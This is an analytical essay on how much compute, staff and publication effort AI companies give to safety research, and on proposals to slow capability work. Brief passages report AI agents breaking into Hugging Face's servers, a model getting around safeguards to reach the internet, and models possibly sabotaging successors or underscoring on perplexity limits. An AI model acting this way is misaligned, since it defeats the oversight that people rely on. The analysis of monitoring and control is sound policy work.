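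Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict definition of capability compute. It covers all compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. That includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and any inference inside the company that supports this work. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, and discuss where to draw the line in Supplement C. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that limiting the work covered by such a definition should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to get around it. They also say that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. They would much rather count harmless work as capability research than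 fail to count real capability research.

Training from human feedback is hard to classify under any such rule. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. The model may learn to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but it also learns to follow instructions, which is much of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. Both often come from the same training run, which is all capability compute under Dean and Larsen's rule.

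Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help researchers catch a model that is deceiving them. It can also help engineers find and fix the cause of a model's repeated failures at a task. This overlap between safety and capability work hardly affects estimates of compute, since Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. It affects staff counts much more, because a team of thirty interpretability researchers may use few chips but still be a large part of a company's safety staff.

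Companies also run classifiers, which are models that check other models' inputs and outputs for misuse. Classifiers reduce risk while they run, but they are an ongoing expense and produce no research findings. Dean and Larsen put them in a separate category. Spending in this category can be large. For example, OpenAI's monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs.

Evaluations are the hardest work to classify as safety or capability research. A safety team can test whether a model can break into a computer network to learn how dangerous it is, while a capability team can use the same test to learn which skills the model still lacks. Dean and Larsen propose classifying evaluations by whether they significantly affect capabilities. They also propose that companies record whether each inference job feeds into training. This record would show whether a company trained its models on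 the test tasks, but not whether its engineers used the results to choose the next training data.

A strict rule suits a regulator who wants to limit capability research, because a company can't escape the limit by calling its work safety research, but it is a poor measure of how much a company does for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it simplistic to demand that all work directly reduce risk, since accidents also depend on factors such as the quality of monitoring tools, the cost of safety features and the attitudes of staff. Some work is also neither capability research nor safety research. Westover and Sheffield's exempt category includes some narrow product development, so a company could do plenty of exempt work without making anything safer.

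The most informative report would therefore separate work that helps only safety, work that helps only capability, and work that helps both. Gan's finding that overlooking spillover is a serious mistake is another reason to disclose the work that helps both.

### One week at Anthropic

From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Among research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 percent. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

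Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they exclude the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers and work that improves both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen's rule for such work is similar.

The mixed work could easily add more to Anthropic's safety share than the 6 percent already counted. A looser count that included it would put safety at 7 percent of research compute if the mixed work took 1 percent, and at 26 percent if it took 20 percent.

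A classifier sorted the workloads. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the disclosure, writes that outsiders would need two things to check the result, the category definitions, published with the figures, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample of workloads. Both seem necessary, because if the classifier wrongly labelled only 3 percent of the capability compute as safety research, that error would account for almost half of the 6 percent.

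A single week can also be unrepresentative, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company ordinarily uses 100 units of research compute a week, 9 of them for safety. In a week when a large training run adds 50 units, the safety share falls from 9 to 6 percent, even though safety researchers still use 9 units. In a week between large runs, the share would be higher than usual. Figures for a whole year would avoid this problem.

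The 12 percent figure is more interesting for the final stretch, when AI is supposed to do most of the research. The two figures together put some limits on what is happening. If AI-driven research takes a fraction f of all research compute, the safety share in everything else must be

(6% − 12% × f) ÷ (1 − f)

AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because a larger share would make the safety share of the remaining compute negative. If it used 26 percent, the safety share of the rest was about 3.9 percent. The 26 percent is only an illustration. Anthropic says Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but that is a share of tasks, and some tasks use far more compute than others.

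If AI-driven research grew to 60 percent of research compute and both safety shares stayed the same, the overall share would rise to about 8.8 percent without anyone deciding to raise it. It could just as well fall if the company gave most of the new AI labour to capability work.

Even so, 12 percent is far above the 0.1 percent that Cotra warned about, though a commenter on Byrnes's essay assumed 100 percent for Anthropic in 2023. Using 12 percent would lower the commenter's estimate of Anthropic's contribution to safety from a third of all automated research to 4 percent.

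Outsiders have little to compare these figures with. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that several of the most resource-intensive AI systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now come without published training code, model sizes, dataset sizes or training times. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like these, with access similar to its own risk assessors'. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for every frontier company to publish such figures regularly and have auditors check them. For now the 6 percent is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, though a company keen to look careful would seem to have little reason to invent such a low number.

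### Safety as a share of all compute

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, and Anthropic also uses a great many chips to serve customers. To convert the figure, multiply it by the share of all compute that goes to research:

safety share of all compute = 6% × (research compute ÷ all compute)

The July figures do not determine the last term, so the table uses several values for it. The final column adds 4 percent of all compute for safety classifiers, a figure from Dean and Larsen's example of what a company might disclose.

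| Research as a share of all compute | Safety research as a share of all compute | With classifiers at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 2.4 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 55 percent | 3.3 percent | 7.3 percent |
| 68 percent | 4.1 percent | 8.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 4.8 percent | 8.8 percent |

The 55 percent row matches the split in Gan's model for a company at full speed, with 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety. The 68 percent row matches Dean and Larsen's example, in which capability research takes 64 percent of compute and other research takes 4 percent. Other research is therefore 5.9 percent of research compute, almost exactly Anthropic's figure.

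So a reasonable guess is that safety research took 3 to 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute that week, on a strict definition. Anthropic would have to roughly quadruple that share to reach the constant 14.8 percent that Gan calculates for a regulated company. The gap would be smaller on a looser definition, which Gan's model allows.

The definition of "all compute" is also debatable. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that a developer may not control the chips behind these cloud services and so may be unable to move them to research. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute: 60 for research, 25 for customers it serves directly and 15 for customers it serves through cloud partners. If safety gets 6 percent of the research compute, it gets 3.6 units. That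 is 3.6 percent of the total, but 4.2 percent if the company leaves out the 15 units it can't reassign.

Companies record these sales differently, so their accounts don't settle the matter. Anthropic counts all the revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If both had published what share of the compute they paid for went to safety, the two numbers would not have been comparable.

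Chips also differ in speed, so a team's share of the chips can differ from its share of the computing power. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes from Anthropic's video for investors that the company trains and serves Claude on several kinds of chip, including Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. If safety researchers have 10 of a company's 100 chips, but theirs are half as fast as the rest, they have only 5.3 percent of the computing power. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into one unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and publish the conversion rates.

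### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document in which an American company describes its business and risks to investors before selling shares to the public. The filing is the best guide to what competes with safety work for Anthropic's chips.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so the company is counting on sales to grow very fast. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) notes that customers can leave at any time and that the commitments could put heavy pressure on profit margins if demand slows.

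This gives Anthropic a strong reason to use its chips to serve customers, but it could occasionally help safety research. If demand fell short, the company would still have to pay for the chips its customers weren't using, and it could give those to safety researchers without losing sales. Capability teams would want the spare chips too, though, and a company short of revenue would probably think it needed a better model to win customers back.

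Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will not slow its development or go further in other ways unless the whole industry has to do the same. He also reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In his view, the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

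The law allows Anthropic to accept such costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders will hold just over half of the votes on most other matters. Directors could approve an expensive delay without breaking their duty to shareholders, but this structure doesn't oblige them to.

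*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its huge compute deals, its heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, and a new version of its safety policy that drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Dario Amodei answered with decisions that he said had helped safety at a commercial cost, such as delaying the release of the company's Mythos model and running very strict safeguards against biological weapons. He called the compute spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

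Both lists may well be accurate. The items on Amodei's mostly don't appear in the compute figures. Strict biological safeguards run on classifiers, which the 6 percent excludes, and these safeguards also drive away some customers. Delaying a release can cost even more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, each month of delay would cost $560 million in sales without necessarily increasing the safety share.

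A delayed release also leaves the company free to use the model internally. If the model is good at AI research, the company can use it during the delay to help build its successor. The delay makes customers and the public safer from misuse, but progress toward AGI continues at the same speed. For the risks that concern Gan or the AI Futures Project, what the model does inside the company during a delay matters at least as much as the delay itself.

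In a later amendment to the S-1, filed on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was unsure. The July figures are from four months earlier, so they make a useful baseline. If Anthropic means to shift resources to safety as AI takes over its research, later figures should be higher than 6 and 12 percent.

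### Counting people

In the final stretch, safety research may run short of people who can choose problems and judge results, and headcount is a closer measure of this than compute. Hendrycks and Mazeika list headcount among a safety team's resources, along with compute and the budget for collecting data. The first item on their list is whether a safety team exists at all.

Counting safety staff requires its own definition of who counts. For example, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute, who wrote up Anthropic's measurements, presumably don't train models to be safer or more capable. A narrow definition of safety researcher would exclude them, but Hendrycks and Mazeika's broader view would include people who make it easier for society to oversee AI companies.

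Counting staff by job title can understate or overstate a company's safety work. If 200 people who train a company's main model each spend a tenth of their time making it refuse dangerous requests, the company has the equivalent of 20 full-time staff on that problem, even if nobody has "safety" in their title. Another company could have a safety team of 20 who spend half their time testing whether new products give embarrassing answers. Kokotajlo's 2024 count for OpenAI left out staff who made current products safer.

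How a company arranges its teams also affects how easily outsiders can count its safety staff. They can try to find out how big a separate safety department is and notice if it shrinks. If the company spreads the same people across its research teams, they may have more influence on how it builds its models, but a change in their number is much harder to see.

For most developers, the common ranking by safety effort rests on reputation. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) gives the order that people in AI safety generally believe, with Anthropic first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Staff counts might confirm or overturn this order. The blog's author also knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to have more trouble than those elsewhere getting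 resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand and concerns only a few people, but a headcount would miss the problem because it includes researchers who can't get chips.

Financial accounts are little help in estimating safety staffing. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Safety spending is spread across all four categories. For Anthropic, Epoch could not separate staff costs from other expenses.

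AI labour is also making human headcount a less useful measure of how much work goes into safety. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform, according to Park. If the 12 percent safety share of AI-driven research compute applied to them, about 3,600 would have been working on safety. Many of them may have been doing something other than research, so the number could be far lower. But even a few hundred agents could do more routine work than a human safety team.

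Overseeing those agents already takes few people. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of the most urgent reach a human reviewer. An outsider would learn very little about a system like this from an increase in safety staff from 50 to 60, and more from knowing whether the right 50 transcripts are sent to human reviewers.

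### Counting publications

Research papers and blog posts are easier to count than staff or chips because they are public. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. A Google model, Gemini Flash 3, read each title and estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities, or something else. The study rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety work changed over time.

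Anthropic's share fell steadily, which surprised the author most. OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their 2025 publications might rank them equally.

This is decent evidence about what the companies publish but weak evidence about what they work on. The falling share at Anthropic may only mean the company now has more products to write about, as the author acknowledges. If it published 8 safety posts out of 10 one year and 15 out of 30 a few years later, the share would fall from 80 to 50 percent even though the number of safety posts had almost doubled.

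The sample is also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Rounding each post to either safety or not safety adds more error. Ten posts that each have a 45 percent chance of being about safety would count as no safety posts, although four or five would be expected based on the model's estimates. Titles can also omit safety work, since the announcement of a new model may come with a hundred pages of safety tests.

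Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time. Google DeepMind lists its papers in an index, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to feature on their websites, and OpenAI seems to feature less. The author thinks DeepMind's share is probably the closest to how its researchers spend their time. A short post about a small experiment counts as much as a project that took twenty people a year. The author suggests counting preprints instead, to allow comparisons with more companies, and considers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of the exercise.

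### Why the measures disagree

Two companies that do similar amounts of safety research can look very different, depending on how it is measured. In an invented example, each company spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on research staff.

| Safety's share of | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| Research staff, by number and pay | 20 percent | 8 percent |
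| Research budget | 6.4 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Publications | 60 percent | 25 percent |

Company A employs many people on interpretability and theory, who need few chips and like to publish. Company B has a smaller group that runs large experiments on its best models and keeps most of the results secret. Company A leads on staff and publications, while Company B leads on compute and therefore on budget, since most of the money goes to compute. A regulator who looked only at compute would tell Company A to do more on safety, although it might be making more progress than Company B.

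The share of compute that a company gives to safety doesn't show how much compute that is, because companies differ in size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A company with 12 percent of the world's compute that gives 3 percent of it to safety uses more compute for safety than a company with 1 percent that gives 20 percent, so it can do more safety research. But if capability research raises the danger in proportion to the compute it uses, the larger company also creates more danger for its safety researchers to deal with, and the share is a better measure than the total.

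A company can put substantial effort into safety with a small share of its compute, because much safety research needs little. In an April 2026 demonstration described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for 800 hours in total. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who worked for a week. The compute cost about $18,000. Anthropic's projections for 2025, as reported by Epoch AI, imply costs of about $9.7 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. One percent of that would have paid for about 5,400 such projects, far more than the company's staff could devise and check. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes enormous compute however few people work on it.

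Anthropic itself argues that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. The argument has merit, but any company could use it to excuse giving safety any share of its compute, however small. It is also less convincing for the work that matters most late in the final stretch. Testing a training method on a small model takes very little compute, but finding out whether it still works on a frontier model may take a large fraction of the compute used in the original training.

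The share of compute a company gives to safety doesn't by itself show whether its safety researchers have enough. If a company gives them 4 percent and approves every sensible request, it is short of ideas or people and more chips would do little, whereas a company that gives them 10 percent but turns down half of what they ask for is holding the research back by limiting compute. Lack of compute did hold back OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to the people who told Fortune about its rejected requests. Companies could publish how much compute their safety researchers asked for and how much they received, which would measure the shortage better than a more precise figure for the share.

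## Proposals to require a safety share or slow capability research

A company that publishes a low safety share has no duty to raise it. Some proposals would require companies to meet a minimum for safety research. Others would limit capability research and let the company decide how to use the freed chips.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, made the best-known proposal for a minimum. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For a company that spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on research staff, a third would be $3.3 billion. Even if all its researchers worked on safety, the company would still have to devote $1.3 billion of compute to it, or 17 percent of its research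 compute. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026, on a strict definition.

The call had no means of enforcement. "Ethical use" is also broad enough that a company could count work on privacy or biased answers towards the one-third share. That work is valuable but would do little to keep a superhuman system under control.

### Minimum shares of compute

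In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed rules that the US government could enforce. In its example, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, including the training of new models. Either minimum alone would slow a company's capability research if the government set it high enough. The group recommends both, because serving customers keeps revenue coming in and the safety research makes use of the extra time.

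The AI Futures Project's example would require a company to devote at least five times as much to safety as to capability. This is much stricter than the call in *Science*, which would let a company devote twice as much to capability as to safety. The 70 percent minimum also protects customers, so the compute for safety would come from capability research.

The group doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research, so an auditor would mainly check that the company had published its work. The company could still use the 25 percent for capability research, but its rivals would get the findings too. As an invented example, suppose an experiment costs $10 million and finds a trick that would save each of three companies $15 million. If the company that ran the experiment keeps the trick secret, it gains $5 million and its rivals gain nothing. If it has to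 publish, it still gains $5 million, but each rival gains $15 million without paying for the experiment.

The incentive is weaker than this example suggests, because the company has to spend the 25 percent on published work anyway, and the chips cost the same whether they go to interpretability or to better training methods. A company might therefore choose capability research that helps it more than anyone else, such as methods suited to its own type of chip. The AI Futures Project expects some of this. In its modelling, it assumes that the safety compute advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Gan uses the same one-fifth rate of spillover. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a company that cut capability research from 50 percent of compute to an effective 10 percent would still advance at about 45 percent of its former pace.

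Requiring publication can also hinder safety research, since companies may keep their frontier code out of any experiment they have to publish. The group would therefore let companies get advance approval to withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance was published. These exceptions bring back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, because auditors have to recognise a capability advance before they can insist on its publication.

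The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent it all on capability research. Officials would adjust the publication rules until the compute produced safety results without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to about 25 percent. Five percent is a little above the 3 to 4 percent of all compute that Anthropic probably gave to safety research in July, though Anthropic doesn't publish everything. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

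The group thinks it would be about as good to keep the research private and have auditors check it. The auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability findings in its own models. Officials would then adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. Experiments could still use frontier code, but the auditors would have to make the same distinction that the group expects regulators to find very hard.

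The minimum for customers also has loopholes. A company could sell access to a friendly firm, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The group proposes that companies agree to do neither. It would rely on whistleblowers and auditors with wide internal access to catch violations, and on harsh penalties to deter them.

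A government with no time to prepare could raise the minimum share of computing power reserved for outside customers to 100 percent. This would amount to a pause, since a company would have to leave any chip idle when it wasn't serving a customer. Staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a company that expected the rule could generate training data in advance to use afterwards.

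The group also proposes limiting which models may help with AI research. A company could use a model for this only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, and models able to sabotage their successors' training would have to wait longer for an opportunity to do so. The rule would slow research more as AI contributes more, and a great deal once AI does most of the work. People who doubt that AI will dramatically speed up research could therefore accept the rule, since it would hardly slow anything if they are right.

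### Counting the compute

A minimum safety share is useful only if somebody can check that companies meet it. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen set out a procedure for checking that starts with a database of every job run on a company's chips.

Each entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets. Entries for inference also include the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text it processed) and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data. When an AI agent launches an experiment, the entry names the agent and links to any further jobs the experiment starts. These links will matter more as agents take over research, because without them an auditor may find thousands of jobs that no person can explain.

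The company then converts all chip-hours into one unit and sorts the jobs by Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capability research, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much compute sits idle in spare machines, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use. Without that estimate, it could hide a training run by reporting the chips as idle.

The company then publishes, perhaps every two weeks, its overall division of compute, its methods, its conversion rates, a list of unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If the true figure were 2 percent, the sample would probably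 include none. The company would write the descriptions itself, however, so readers might not recognise a disguised project.

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that the California law SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to a place where misreporting carries real liability, such as the company's financial reports. They expect the liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully. Two of their biggest worries are that a company could, without lying, run capability research on somebody else's chips or classify ambiguous jobs in its own favour. They would have each report state that the company is doing neither.

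Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They argue that auditors could still keep the error to about 6 percent with additional measures.

Their example shows what a company might report with and without a limit on capability research. The last row is what remains after subtracting the first two.

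| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66 percent | 20 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Everything else | 15 percent | 29 percent |

Without pacing, the last row consists of safeguard classifiers (4 percent), idle chips (7 percent) and research that does not improve capability (4 percent). If classifiers and idle chips stayed the same, the limit would leave up to 18 percent for such research. But the company could instead add classifiers or leave more chips idle, so a limit on capability research is no substitute for a minimum on safety research.

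By Gan's square-root rule, cutting capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute would at first slow capability progress to about 55 percent of its former pace. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, capability research would regain its original amount of compute after about ten months. A limit meant to last longer would have to tighten over time.

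The 6 percent error is tolerable when checking a large cut in capability research. If it means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 20 percent for capability research might really be using 26 percent. It would then advance about 14 percent faster than it should, but still much more slowly than at 66 percent. The same error would ruin a 5 percent minimum for safety, because a company that reported 5 percent might be giving safety nothing. A large cut in capability research is therefore easier to verify than a small safety share, which is a good reason to publish the safety work as well as count the compute it uses.

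### The letter and Amodei's essays

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asked for less than either of these schemes. It requested US support for an international effort, but did not specify a safety share or commit the signatories or their employers to anything. Sam Altman and other AI leaders then said they supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

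In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's findings about Anthropic later supported this judgement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

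In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning is much like Bostrom's argument that delay is most valuable once researchers have the real system to study.

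The plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed itself to doing this. The second is common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Both are requests to others. None of the steps sets a safety share. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but this does not commit the company to a number.

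In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Pacing the frontier would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The proposal again includes no safety share.

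Anthropic also took two steps on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research, though safety and security teams can use it. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model until at least January. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He may extend it if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

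The step closest to a safety share is Anthropic's transfer of staff from capability research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already left the company's main capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving, including several of its most senior capability leads. Each move shifts labour from capability research to safety work and brings safety teams someone who knows the frontier code. But nobody can calculate a share from these figures without knowing how large the teams were, and some of the staff will protect the model's weights from theft, which is not what Bengio or the AI Futures Project meant by safety research.

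Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, and Anthropic can end them when it likes. The company has actually taken these steps, at some sacrifice, but they are no more binding than OpenAI's 2023 pledge was.

### How much delay the steps would buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what the waiting periods would achieve if they applied throughout the final stretch. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

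| Waiting period | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by much less, only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods during those six weeks and use them when training starts.

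In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would give a total delay of 84 days, and even that assumes no progress during the waits. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and he objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if everyone has to.

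Lifland views the proposal more favourably. He calls the waiting period promising and thinks the 14-day version is useful practice. But he thinks getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China. In August, his group had been divided on whether to slow down aggressively and immediately.

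Both criticisms are fair about the length of the delay. A few weeks would not be enough to solve a problem that needs years of successive discoveries. The extra weeks could help more with measurable problems, since Anthropic's agents needed only hours to beat researchers' ideas on some of them. The benefit also depends on how many people and chips work on safety during the wait, which the proposed waiting period does not specify.

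### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has slowed down at least once. Lotz reports that in September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Altman wrote that month that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence can get, with safeguards in place before each increase. The limits would change over time. Because this is a proposed agreement, it doesn't bind OpenAI until others join.

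A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested how to measure such a limit. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) says it could rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it gave two successive pieces probabilities of ½ and ⅛, its perplexity over the two is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the companies would agree not to go below some value. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, links the proposal to the industry's alarm after METR's report and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

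Perplexity is attractive because companies can compute it on the same hidden texts and compare the results, and a model can't easily score better than its real ability. It could score worse than its real ability, though, which would help a company stay within the limit. Perplexity also misses much of what makes an agent dangerous. Companies improve agents by training them on long tasks after pretraining, and this can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit based only on perplexity would push companies towards that kind of training.

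A limit on capability also doesn't specify how companies should use their chips in the meantime. The only safety share OpenAI has promised is still 20 percent of the compute it had in July 2023.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

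None of the four layers sets a safety share or limits the pace of capability research. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Its outside auditors could also be useful for a future rule on compute, since a company that already lets auditors test its controls has less reason to refuse them its usage logs.

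A law would be binding, but by early December Congress had not passed one. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to pacing capability research, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models cause to third parties without being instructed to. None of these measures requires a safety share. A limit on capability growth might lead companies to do more safety research, especially if better safety evidence let them increase capabilities faster, but they could equally use the freed chips to serve customers.

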